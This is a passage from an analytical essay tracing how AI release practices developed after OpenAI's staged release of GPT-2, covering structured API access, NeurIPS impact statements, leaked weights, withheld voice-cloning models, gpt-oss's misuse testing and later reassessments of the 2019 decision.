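The GPT-2 decision started a debate about publication that ended without an agreed rule. A CSET writer looking back on 2019 called the debate the year's most attention-grabbing discussion of AI governance, but added that machine-learning researchers had not settled on firm norms. Over the next six years, laboratories and conferences tried several ways of handling risky research, some of them strongly influenced by GPT-2 and others that would probably have appeared anyway.

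A later release practice has a documented link to GPT-2 if people involved in it made the connection themselves. The link is plausible if an organisation that knew the GPT-2 case well did something similar but gave other reasons. It is absent if the known reasons are unrelated to GPT-2.

| Practice | Year | Link to GPT-2 | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI's publication project | 2019–2021 | Documented | Anger at other AI research, such as work on faces |
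| Impact statements at NeurIPS | 2020 | Absent | A 2018 proposal and complaints about papers from 2019 |
| GPT-3's paid interface | 2020 | Documented | Revenue and the cost of running the model |
| Stanford's proposed review board | 2022 | Plausible | Researchers' lack of access to large models |
| Stable Diffusion's hosted period | 2022 | Plausible | Ordinary testing before a launch |
| Solaiman's release scale | 2023 | Documented | The growing variety of AI systems |
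| Withheld voice-cloning models | 2023–2024 | Plausible for OpenAI, absent for Microsoft and Meta | Fear of fraud and impersonation |
| Misuse tests on gpt-oss | 2025 | Plausible | OpenAI's later safety rules |

### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups. OpenAI helped to start its project on publication norms, which led to the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). The paper lists GPT-2's staged release first among the experiments that formed the background to the project. It makes six recommendations:

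- Researchers should state in their papers what is new, what it is for, what harm could follow and how much computing they used.
- They should discuss possible consequences with colleagues throughout a project.
- Research leaders should review the risks early, while a team can still change its plans.
- Leaders should praise researchers who point out risks.
- Conferences and journals should check that authors have thought seriously about the consequences.
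- They should set up a separate process for deciding whether a paper is too risky to publish.

Keeping the last two separate protects authors who describe risks frankly, because reviewers who did both jobs might treat a disclosed risk as a reason to reject the paper. The request for computing figures would have helped OpenAI in 2019, because these figures indicate who could afford to reproduce a model.

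The Partnership's six recommendations do not include releasing a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or keeping its weights private. The Partnership had found little agreement at its workshops. Some researchers thought the consequences of their work were not their responsibility, and others felt responsible but didn't know what to do. GPT-2 helped to start the project, but there were other causes, including criticism of studies that claimed to read sexual orientation or trustworthiness from photographs of faces.

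An early attempt to use the Partnership's work went badly. When Salesforce published its CTRL model in September 2019, it wrote that experts at the Partnership had reviewed the release and drawn on values "from across society". Shevlane found that these experts were the Partnership's own staff, who had no procedure for consulting its member organisations and did not recommend that Salesforce publish the model. Salesforce's researchers answered the Partnership's list of questions in private with the company's ethics team and sent the Partnership only a summary of their conclusions. When Shevlane asked to see the answers, Salesforce said they were confidential.

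OpenAI had also judged its own decision, but it published a long report that outsiders could argue with. A private list of questions may make researchers think harder, but it doesn't let anyone else check their reasoning.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, required authors to add a statement about the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. The full GPT-2 had come out only a few months before, so the requirement may be connected to its release.

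The organisers had other reasons. One of them told Shevlane that the previous year's committee had handed them the problem of papers that drew ethical complaints after publication, and gave the example of a program that generated a picture of someone's face from a recording of their voice. The idea for the statements came from Brent Hecht and colleagues, who complained in March 2018, almost a year before OpenAI announced GPT-2, that computing researchers wrote about the benefits of their work and left out the harms.

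Most authors complied with the requirement. In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst and colleagues collected all 1,898 statements from the 2020 conference. Roughly 90% of papers included a statement that did more than say the requirement did not apply, and the average statement was about seven sentences long.

Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns, and the organisers sent flagged papers with strong technical reviews to a group of ethics advisers. Prunkl and colleagues report in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) that the advisers received 13 papers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors rewrote the impact section or removed problematic data.

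A poor statement was not enough to get a paper rejected, and authors knew it. For *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020), Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed researchers about the new requirement to write broader impact statements. More than 75% of those who had submitted papers believed that reviewers ignored the statements completely, and almost 90% thought it was unclear how reviewers would judge them. One respondent compared writing the statements to writing fiction.

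In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with checklist questions about harmful effects and recruited 105 ethics reviewers. In its retrospective on that year, the conference counted 52 papers flagged for potentially harmful applications, more than for any other concern. It rejected one paper on ethical grounds and required changes to eight others before accepting them.

The changes were often to the wording. One paper described a way of identifying chess players by their style of play, which someone might adapt to identify people by how they write. After the ethics reviews, the authors added a section arguing that researchers should study such methods in a harmless setting first. Another paper proposed a way to steer the output of text generators. The ethics reviewers objected that the authors had treated the subject too lightly, not that propagandists might use the method, which had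 been OpenAI's worry about GPT-2. The authors borrowed a reviewer's phrase about an "extremely complex socio-technical problem". The conference accepted both papers after these changes.

The organisers said they wanted to educate researchers rather than police them. Several other conferences adopted similar rules, which may over time change which projects people choose. But a conference can do little to stop a dangerous model from spreading, because many authors put their papers online before review, and most papers describe a general method whose uses nobody can predict. Even if GPT-2 had inspired the statements, they would have been a poor substitute for a decision about whether to release a model's weights.

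### GPT-3 and the paid interface

OpenAI's next language model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI published the technical paper in May 2020 without a blog post or a press campaign. One staff member told Shevlane that the plan was to release "just a really big, dull paper", because the team did not want to attract attention to the model's abilities. Two weeks later, on 11 June, another part of the company announced that customers would be able to use GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API).

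GPT-3 runs on computers that OpenAI controls, and customers use it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. A customer's program sends text and receives the continuation, but never the weights. This approach is called structured access, and Brundage and colleagues had suggested it under another name in 2018. It gave OpenAI several kinds of control that it had lacked with GPT-2.

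- *Vetting.* Developers had to describe a product before launching it, including who would use it and how they would prevent misuse. OpenAI was most wary of products that let people generate large amounts of any text they liked. Its staff sometimes asked for a login and tried a product themselves.
- *Monitoring.* By March 2021, GPT-3 was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day. Nobody could read that much, so OpenAI built programs to search it for particular kinds of misuse, such as election propaganda.
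- *Revocation.* OpenAI could cut off a customer, who would have no copy of the model to fall back on. In April 2021, its monitoring found that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI told the game's makers to add a filter.
- *Gradual widening.* OpenAI began with a small group of testers, kept a waiting list for others, and removed the list by March 2022.

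Shevlane explains why controlling access to GPT-3 was more precise than staged release. OpenAI could let one customer build a grammar checker and forbid another to run fake social media accounts on the same model. With GPT-2, it could only decide which size of model to publish, and a smaller model is worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones. Each GPT-2 release was also permanent, so OpenAI had to predict the misuse of a larger model by watching a smaller one. With GPT-3, it could give people access to the largest model, see what they did and tighten the rules afterwards.

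The interface also helped with researchers' access to the model, which OpenAI had handled badly in 2019. Academics could now experiment on the full model without OpenAI having to trust them with the weights. They could do less than they could have with their own copy, but far more people could take part than under the GPT-2 partnerships, for which OpenAI had named four institutions.

OpenAI still could not detect every deceptive use of GPT-3. In the summer of 2020, Liam Porr, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, persuaded a doctoral student who had access to run prompts for him. He used GPT-3 to write a series of self-help blog posts, one of which reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News. OpenAI did not intervene, and he stopped after two weeks because he had made his point. Readers thought a person had written the posts, but the advice in them was harmless, so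 a program checking the text would have found nothing to flag.

### Why OpenAI chose an interface

The clearest evidence that the 2019 decision influenced a later release is that OpenAI itself connected the interface to GPT-2. In the announcement, OpenAI (2020) addressed the question of what it would do about misuse "given what you've previously said about GPT-2". It said that misuse was hard to prevent once a model was public, and that an interface let it limit access to approved customers and uses. A staff member also told Shevlane that he saw the interface as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2".

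The three reasons OpenAI gave for not publishing GPT-3's weights do not show that GPT-2 was the main cause of that decision. The first was that selling access would help pay for OpenAI's work. The second was that models of this size were so expensive to run that only large companies could have used them. The third was control over misuse.

According to another employee, the interface began around January 2020, when some researchers wanted an easy way for colleagues to experiment with the model. People then realised that it might be good enough to sell, and that a product would help the company's relationship with its investor Microsoft. This account does not mention misuse. In September 2020, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products (OpenAI, 2020).

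The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) opened by pointing out that OpenAI had withheld its text generator in 2019 for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology. The two positions are consistent if the API prevents misuse, but they also serve OpenAI's need for money.

OpenAI had a large investor and an expensive model in GPT-3, so it would probably have sold access even if GPT-2 had never existed. Shevlane guesses that OpenAI would not have published GPT-3's weights for a long time even without the interface. GPT-2 probably had more influence on the product's rules than on the decision to sell access. From the start, OpenAI banned spam, harassment and astroturfing, which were among the uses that had worried people in 2019.

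Some of those rules spread to other companies. Cohere in Canada and AI21 Labs in Israel also built large language models, sold access to them and published guidelines very similar to OpenAI's. Shevlane noticed that AI21's terms of use often linked its own name to OpenAI's Charter, apparently by mistake. This is good evidence that AI21 had studied OpenAI's documents, but both companies also had a commercial reason to keep their weights private.

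### What OpenAI could see through the interface

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found people advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. It had limited how much text a customer could generate at once because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles, but a trial showed that these limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules.

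OpenAI had found almost nothing comparable during the staged release of GPT-2. GPT-3 was a better model with more users, which explains part of the difference. But OpenAI could also see what GPT-3's customers were doing, whereas in 2019 it could only search public forums. The GPT-3 findings make the lack of evidence from 2019 a little less reassuring, at least about petty misuse. They don't show how common such misuse was, because OpenAI did not say how many customers it had checked or how much harm the offenders had done.

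### How long GPT-3 stayed out of public hands

Connor Leahy, who had kept his weak copy of GPT-2 private in 2019, changed his position for GPT-3. He helped lead EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who wanted to rebuild GPT-3 and publish it so that researchers with little money could study how it worked. EleutherAI released a model with 6 billion parameters in the summer of 2021 and one with 20 billion in February 2022. GPT-3, released in 2020, was still almost nine times as large as the second model.

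The delay came mostly from the cost and difficulty of training. GPT-3 had to be split across many machines, which Leahy said he could not have managed alone. Google's free computing programme, which had supplied the computing for the GPT-2 copies, could not offer enough capacity. The cloud company CoreWeave then agreed to provide the hardware, but a worldwide chip shortage delayed its orders. In May 2022, Meta published its OPT models, but it gave the largest, OPT-175B, which was the same size as GPT-3, only to researchers who applied.

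The public had a model about as good as the full GPT-2 after six months, whereas almost two years passed between GPT-3's paper and Meta's release of OPT-175B. Other companies had built models of that size sooner. Microsoft and NVIDIA, for example, announced one with 530 billion parameters in October 2021 but kept it private. GPT-3 stayed exclusive for so long because few groups could pay for the computing, and most companies that could kept their models private or sold access to them. OpenAI's staff did not expect the advantage to last, and one described it as "tiny" and "a year, at best".

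The interface also did not limit what other laboratories could learn from the GPT-3 paper. The paper showed that a much larger model of a familiar design could perform many tasks from a few examples, which encouraged others to build large models too. Leahy thought this insight was far more dangerous than the model, and that publishing the paper had done almost all the damage. OpenAI had delayed the paper by some months because of this concern.

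### A scale of options and a proposed board

By 2023, laboratories had many options besides publishing a model or withholding it. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* arranged the options on a scale with six levels.

| Level | What outsiders can use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, though the developer may publish samples | DeepMind's language model Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions, over a period of time | GPT-2 |
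| Hosted | A website or app run by the developer | The image generator Midjourney |
| API | The model, through their own programs | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The weights, training data, code and documentation | The language model BLOOM |

Moving down the scale makes it easier for outsiders to examine a model and harder for the developer to control its use. The scale is linked to GPT-2 through Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on that release. But staged release does not fit the scale very well, because it describes when people get access, while the other levels describe what kind of access they get. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, for example, but offered the same kind of access, a download, at every stage.

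Solaiman also found that restricted releases of language models became more common after GPT-2. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters mostly remained open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Companies may have learned caution from GPT-2, but these models also became expensive to train and valuable to sell in the same years. Commercial motives alone would have produced much the same trend, so it is weak evidence that GPT-2 changed anyone's mind.

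A scale of release levels leaves open who should choose the level. In 2021 the Partnership on AI listed advisory bodies for AI research as a subject for further work. In May 2022, Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University proposed an independent review board to help decide who could study unreleased models. A developer would announce which models it was willing to share. Researchers would explain what they wanted to study, what access they needed and how they would manage the risks. The board would assess each request and make a recommendation, and access could widen in stages.

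The proposal would have improved on OpenAI's partnerships in 2019, when the company chose its own examiners and approved their plans. It would also have addressed a concern of Rowan Zellers, who disliked deciding alone which researchers could have Grover. However, the developer would still make the final decision and could decline to take part. The proposal was written with knowledge of the GPT-2 case, so a link is plausible, but it also responded to a wider complaint that academics could not study the models that companies were building.

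### When the weights got out

The staged release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI, failed quickly. In August 2022, the company let people use the model on its own servers before publishing the weights. According to Solaiman, someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release began. Stability AI had planned to publish them anyway and did so that month, so the leak probably made little difference in the end. But it showed that developers can't rely on learning from one stage before starting the next unless they keep the weights secure in the meantime.

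In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied, much as the Grover team had done with its own model in 2019. About a week later, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. Solaiman had warned that such selective sharing was unreliable because researchers pass files to one another without the developer seeing. OpenAI's partners had kept GPT-2 private, but there were only a few of them and they had signed a legal agreement.

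Microsoft tried another compromise with DialoGPT, a chatbot based on GPT-2. It was worried about offensive replies, so it published the model without the code that turns its predictions into text. Shevlane points out that this could not separate good uses from bad ones. The chatbot was fully usable by anyone who found replacement code and unusable by everyone else.

These failures make structured access look better than any method that distributes the model's weights. They also suggest that a laboratory should not start a staged release unless it is prepared for the full model to become public ahead of schedule.

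### Voice-cloning systems

Some companies continued to withhold models entirely. In January 2023, Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, which could imitate a person's voice from a three-second recording. They warned that people might use it to impersonate someone or fool a voice-identification system, and Microsoft did not publish the model. In June, Meta announced a speech generator called Voicebox and said it would not release the model or code because of the risk of misuse. It published a paper and audio samples instead.

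In March 2024, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which could copy a voice from 15 seconds of speech. OpenAI said the system was not ready for a wide release and let a small group of partners use it, on condition that they did not impersonate anyone without consent. It also urged banks to stop using customers' voices to confirm their identity. OpenAI was already using the same technology for the preset voices in its products, so it was withholding only the ability to copy a new voice.

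The claim that no major developer withheld a model between GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is therefore wrong. Google also cited misuse in 2022 when it kept its image generator Imagen private. The claim is closer to the truth for general-purpose language models, since companies usually sold access to them through an interface.

OpenAI announced Voice Engine much as it had announced GPT-2. In both cases it described a technology, warned the public about it and asked others to prepare, while keeping the most capable version to itself. The similarity makes a link plausible, though OpenAI's stated concerns were about impersonation in an election year. Microsoft and Meta had an obvious reason for caution regardless of GPT-2, because a cloned voice can help a criminal rob a particular person, which is a more direct danger than an unconvincing news story.

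The voice models posed the same coordination problem as GPT-2. The start-up ElevenLabs released a public voice-cloning service in January 2023, the same month that Microsoft described VALL-E, and soon reported that people were misusing it. Voice cloning was therefore available to the public even though the larger companies could keep their own systems from criminals.

### OpenAI's return to open weights

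On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger had about 117 billion parameters. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had postponed the release in July to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He said that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back", the same concern OpenAI had in 2019. The postponement lasted about three weeks, compared with almost nine months for the full GPT-2.

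OpenAI used a more direct test than it had in 2019. Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company described it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed that a skilled attacker would fine-tune the model, so they fine-tuned it themselves and tried to make it as dangerous as they could. They trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it search the web, and trained another to solve hacking exercises. They then compared both with other models.

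Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a private OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" risk level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues wrote that these results contributed to the decision to publish.

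This is better evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-2 in several ways. The company measured the harmful abilities of the model it was about to release, including abilities that an attacker could add. In February 2019 it had mostly reasoned from samples of text, and the Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing only after smaller versions were public. OpenAI also had a threshold in place before the tests, so a bad result could have counted against release, whereas it never said what finding would make it stop releasing GPT-2.

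The new method also has weaknesses. OpenAI was again testing its own model, and its estimate of the worst case depended on what its testers could achieve. Someone with better data or a better training method might make the model more dangerous than the testers did, and could keep trying for years after the release. The comparison with other open-weight models is also a questionable standard. If each company may publish a model that is slightly more dangerous than the last one, the public risk can grow a great deal without any single release looking reckless. OpenAI had made a similar comparison in May 2019 to justify releasing the 355M version of GPT-2.

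The tests follow more directly from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, than from GPT-2. A link to GPT-2 is still plausible, because OpenAI faced the same irreversible choice both times and remembered the first. Competition helps explain why OpenAI published weights at all. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful open-weight model, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source.

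OpenAI did not use either of the two fine-tuned versions to test the danger that had led it to withhold GPT-2. In April 2025, it had removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, saying it would handle the problem through its usage rules and other policies. OpenAI can enforce those rules on its own service, but they give it no way to stop a propagandist who has downloaded gpt-oss.

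## How the decision-makers judge it now, and what became of the feared harms

In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI and two of the people behind the GPT-2 announcement reassessed the decision and disagreed. Jack Clark thought the team had foreseen the right kinds of misuse but had misjudged when they would arrive and how much they would matter. OpenAI called its behaviour "outsized caution" and blamed a view of AI progress that it no longer held. Miles Brundage replied that this view had nothing to do with the decision.

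### Clark's verdict in 2024

By 2024 Clark had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, another AI company. In *Import AI 375*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2024) revisited the four kinds of misuse that OpenAI had listed in February 2019: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam or phishing. He wrote that "everything we listed here happened", but mostly with much better systems released far later. He also thought the effects had so far been smaller than the team expected.

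He thought the most disruptive use was filling the web with low-grade text to make money, a use OpenAI had not listed. Most of the people doing it meant no particular harm.

Clark thought the team had gone wrong by asking what "an evil OpenAI" would do with the model. He wrote that few groups have that much skill, even among intelligence agencies. Misuse spread only when programs like ChatGPT became simple enough for anyone to use. This fits what OpenAI saw in 2019, when the people discussing misuse on forums seemed to understand little about machine learning. It also complicates the case for structured access. A company can watch its customers and cut them off, but a convenient service also reaches many people who could never have set up a downloaded model.

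The February announcement gave no dates for the four harms. The mistaken forecast was largely Clark's own. He had told MIT Technology Review that the technology might be ready for propaganda in "one or two years", and he was not far off about what it could do. GPT-3 came out in 2020, and that summer a student used it to write blog posts that many readers thought a person had written. Widespread harm did not follow as quickly, because people also have to want such text and find it worth the effort.

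Clark also conceded that OpenAI had not done enough experiments to support its list of harms. For example, it had warned about impersonation without testing it. He contrasted this with the study of machine-written news, which he thought had given the discussion some facts. But the Cornell researchers began that study in July 2019, after OpenAI had announced that it was withholding the model. At the time of the announcement, OpenAI had text samples and an Amazon review generator, but had published no experiment on readers for any of the four harms.

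Another of his lessons concerned cost. Clark put the price of training GPT-2 at $100,000 in 2019 and at most $500 in 2024, after doubling both estimates to be careful. If the price fell at a steady rate, the time it took to halve was:

Halving time = 60 months ÷ log₂(100,000 ÷ 500) ≈ 8 months

*GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) gave an even lower figure of around $20, although the $20 training run Willison had described elsewhere produced only the smallest version. Clark concluded that nobody can control a technology whose price falls this quickly. That is a strong argument against trying to keep GPT-2 private for years, but a weaker one against a six-month delay, during which the price would have fallen by less than half.

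He also suspected that withholding the model had led people to make more copies of it to prove OpenAI wrong. This was true of the Brown University students, but Salesforce had its own reasons for building CTRL.

All this made Clark cautious about regulation. He was wary of licences for AI developers, new government agencies and rules that would burden open models, since governments rarely give up a power once they have it. He preferred a few measures that would be useful however AI developed. The one he still felt sure about was OpenAI's request, in the 2019 announcement, that governments measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

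Anthropic sells AI models, so Clark had a commercial interest in light regulation. But he was also criticising his own past work, which makes the essay more credible than a defence would have been. He wrote that significant regulation might become necessary if the technology kept improving as he expected.

### OpenAI's explanation in 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump, when AI systems went from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now expected a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last.

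If the important system will be quite unlike today's, a laboratory can't learn much about its dangers by watching people use today's models. It can only practise caution by treating weak systems as though they were powerful, which OpenAI wrote was "the approach we took for GPT-2". If progress is gradual, each release is a chance to learn how to make the next one safe, and OpenAI wrote that on this view "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In this approach, which it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases a system, studies how people use it and improves the safeguards.

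OpenAI seems to have revised the passage about GPT-2. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi quoted a version in which the company called its caution "disproportionate", but the passage now says "outsized". The quoted version also said OpenAI "didn't release the model", and the present text adds "initially". That correction is fair, since OpenAI released the full model less than nine months after announcing it.

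### What the 2019 documents support

Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI before leaving, objected on X within days. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reported him as saying that none of the GPT-2 decision rested on expecting a sudden jump. He said the release had foreshadowed iterative deployment and was "100% consistent" with it, because OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one.

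The documents from 2019 mostly support him. OpenAI's February announcement did not mention artificial general intelligence. Its two reasons for withholding the model were that people might misuse it and that researchers needed to discuss what to publish. It described GPT-2 as a "direct scale-up" of its predecessor and expected results to improve further with more computing power and data, which is a forecast of gradual progress. Clark told the US Congress much the same in June 2019. He testified that people could not yet control a model's text very well but that ordinary research would change this, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. In his 2024 essay, he recalled that the team had seen in GPT-2 "all the successors to it" that they could build by making it larger.

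OpenAI's version has some basis, because some people did see the decision as practice. The senior staff member who called it partly "a symbolic thing" wanted to change researchers' habits before the stakes became high. Buck Shlegeris, who persuaded Connor Leahy to keep his copy private, was also thinking about much more powerful systems. But practice is useful whether those systems arrive suddenly or gradually, so wanting to practise doesn't show that OpenAI expected them to arrive suddenly. Some of its staff may well have privately expected that, but in 2025 OpenAI cited no document or conversation from the time to show that this influenced the decision.

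Brundage overstated his case in the other direction. In February 2019 OpenAI did not say it would release larger versions, and the term "staged release" first appeared in May. OpenAI also could not recall GPT-2 once people had downloaded it, whereas it could correct a mistake with GPT-3 or ChatGPT.

thezvi makes a useful distinction here between open deployment, in which people receive the weights, and closed deployment, in which they don't. A developer can afford to be bolder with closed deployment because it can still respond if something goes wrong. He was less accurate when he suggested that the staged release had let OpenAI test the risk while keeping the ability to turn the model off. That was true only of the versions it had not yet published.

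Brundage also said that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution. He did not name them in the remarks Nolan quoted, so the claim is hard to check.

### Who has to prove what

The argument about history affects how OpenAI treats the next worrying model. If GPT-2 was a needless alarm, anyone who wants to delay a release will have to show that the new model is different. Brundage thought OpenAI was setting up a rule under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them", which he called "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

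OpenAI did not state such a rule. Elsewhere in the same document, it wrote that "the best time to act is before risks fully materialize". It also said it might limit a future model to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself. It added that anyone sharing a model's weights should consider how a malicious user could alter them, which was one of the main worries about GPT-2.

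Still, OpenAI's emphasis had changed. In an earlier post about planning for artificial general intelligence, it had said that its decisions would need "much more caution than society usually applies to new technologies". By 2025, it was presenting release as the normal way to learn about a risk, so holding back needed a special reason.

A simple comparison shows what the burden of proof should depend on. Let p be the chance that releasing a model now would cause a serious harm that a delay would prevent. Let H be the cost of that harm and C the cost of the delay, including the research and useful products that people lose in the meantime. Delay is worthwhile when:

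p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H

If the harm would be 20 times as bad as the delay, waiting makes sense when the chance of harm is above 5%. If a laboratory delayed releases whose chance of harm was just above 5%, about 19 of every 20 delays would turn out to have been unnecessary, but it would still have been right to wait each time. Demanding overwhelming evidence before waiting means requiring harm to be almost certain, however large it might be.

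The comparison also limits what cautious people can claim. If others will publish an equivalent model next week, a delay prevents very little, and p is small even for a dangerous model. OpenAI has used this reasoning more than once. In May 2019 it noted that many groups could already train something like the 355M version of GPT-2. Fortune (2025) reported in April that a change to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework meant it could release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The argument is sound when the rival's model is equivalent, but it also means that the least careful laboratory can lower the standard for everyone.

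In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Shlegeris had worked, complained that OpenAI's plan relied on unproven assumptions and said OpenAI should be responsible for proving them. It also asked what OpenAI meant by "continuous" progress.

The meaning of that word affects how much people can learn from one release about the next. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company makes small changes and releases often. He was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would always differ so little. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that warns about risks from AI, pointed out that with gradual rollouts the public may be exposed to a harmful ability before anyone has dealt with it.

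GPT-2 illustrates Trager's point fairly well. Readers found the 774M version and the full model almost equally credible, so the smaller version was a good guide to the larger one. The 124M version, the only one available to the public for the first three months, was a much poorer guide.

### The four harms

A warning that did not come true at the time can be wrong in different ways. It was false if language models never became useful for the harm in question. It was early if models as good as GPT-2 did the damage later, once more people knew how to use them. It was right about the technology but wrong about the model if the damage required much better systems. In his essay, Clark attributed the misuse mostly to "significantly better AI systems", which suggests that the last case fits the list as a whole.

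His 2024 essay is a judgement by someone involved, and it gives no figures for any of the four harms. Two later studies, from 2025 and 2026, tested how well people and programs recognise machine-written text. Neither measured how much of the world's fake news, impersonation, abuse or spam comes from language models, so they can show what has become possible but not how much harm it does.

Of the feared harms, misleading news has the best evidence about GPT-2 itself. Readers in the Cornell experiments believed many of its stories, though its articles on immigration did not change their opinions. GPT-2 could also invent damaging details about real people. In an example published by Santa Clara University, a user typed one sentence about the sentencing of a former Baltimore mayor. GPT-2 added a made-up account of campaign donations, credited part of it to a local television station, and had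 the mayor admit to breaking Maryland law by "tattling". That odd word would have made a careful reader suspicious, but others might not have read that far.

OpenAI was therefore right that GPT-2, like its successors, could write believable false news. It had much less reason to think that people would use GPT-2 for this, or that the stories would persuade anyone. Detection has improved since then, and Pangram's detector caught 97% of fully machine-written texts in the 2026 study, but identifying a text as machine-written still doesn't show whether its story is false.

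OpenAI had the least evidence for its warning about impersonation, as Clark admitted. GPT-2 could imitate a style, and Grover could make up an author for a newspaper article, but neither is the same as convincing someone that a message comes from a person they know. The clearest later cases involve voice cloning, such as the misuse of ElevenLabs' service. GPT-2 is a different kind of system and could not have cloned a voice at any size. These cases support OpenAI's broader remark in 2019 that fake text, images, audio and video would add to one another's effects, but they do little to support the specific claim about GPT-2.

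*Abusive or faked posts.* As Eric Zelikman argued in 2019, GPT-2's trouble with long passages hardly mattered for short posts, so it was better suited to faking them than to most other misuse. In the 2025 study of tweets, people's accuracy fell to 54% after the researchers fine-tuned the models, which is too low to give readers much protection against fake accounts.

The result concerns fake posts more than abusive ones, because an insult hurts whether or not the reader thinks a person wrote it. The most direct evidence on abuse comes from OpenAI's GPT-3 service, where the company found customers acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI did not say how many of them posted the results. "Early" is a reasonable verdict on fake posts, since GPT-2 may already have been good enough to write them. The evidence on abusive posts is too limited to support any of the three verdicts.

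*Spam and phishing.* In 2019, people discussing the misuse of GPT-2 mentioned spam and phishing most often, and OpenAI later caught GPT-3 customers advertising dubious medical products. The low-grade web pages that Clark described in 2024 resemble spam. He did not count them as something OpenAI had foreseen, because their makers are after advertising money rather than trying to defraud anyone, but the underlying prediction was similar, that text would become so easy to produce that people would produce far too much of it.

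Phishing depends more on quality, especially when the attacker writes to one victim, and GPT-2 was poor at keeping facts straight. In the same 2025 document that described its treatment of GPT-2 as outsized caution, OpenAI listed phishing, scams and personalised propaganda among the misuses of AI that it worries about. It was therefore criticising how it had treated one weak model in 2019, not its concern about these kinds of misuse.

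### Whether the decision was reasonable in February 2019

The Decoder wrote that the feared harms had "never materialized" by the time OpenAI released the full model. As far as anyone could see, that was the outcome, but OpenAI did not have this information in February. It is fairer to judge its decision by what it knew then and what it could have found out.

OpenAI had real evidence for some caution. GPT-2 was far better than earlier systems at predicting words that depend on a long passage, a task The Gradient said had been too hard for every existing approach. It could write a reasonable news story about half the time on familiar subjects, and fine-tuning gave users more control. Nobody outside OpenAI had studied a model like it. OpenAI also knew it could publish the weights later but could never take them back, which is a good reason to wait briefly even when the chance of harm is low.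 thezvi relies on this when he writes that the concerns look silly now, "but that's hindsight".

Critics also had a reasonable case at the time. The Next Web argued that OpenAI had got better text simply by adding computing power and data, which was neither "sexy" nor "scary". This is right about the method, but an ordinary improvement can still make a tool good enough for a new use. The objection about copying is harder to answer. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said in 2019 that the staged release was not particularly useful "because the work is very easily replicable", although it might set a precedent. OpenAI had admitted in its announcement that others could rebuild the model. It could expect to delay only people who could not train a model themselves, and only by some months at most.

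A short delay was reasonable on those facts. Researchers lost some time with the full model, but the delay gave a chance to check a risk that nobody had measured. But the checking should have started sooner. The first Cornell survey needed about 500 readers, one newspaper article and three generated stories. OpenAI could have arranged something similar before the announcement, when it already had the full model and had worried for months about "deep fakes for text". It could also have let a few outside researchers test the model before journalists did.

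OpenAI's weakest choice was to withhold the model without setting a release date or naming a result that would decide whether to release it. If it had done either, the reader studies and the copies that appeared by September could have ended the delay on terms everyone already knew.

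## Claude Mythos Preview and the 2026 decisions to withhold models

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview and let only selected organisations use it, for defensive security work. It feared that attackers would use the model to break into computer systems. Two of the company's founders, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, had helped write the GPT-2 announcement, and commentators soon compared the two decisions. Anthropic had much stronger evidence for its fear than OpenAI had for its own in 2019, and it said what it would need before it could offer the public a similar model.

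### Who could use the model, and why

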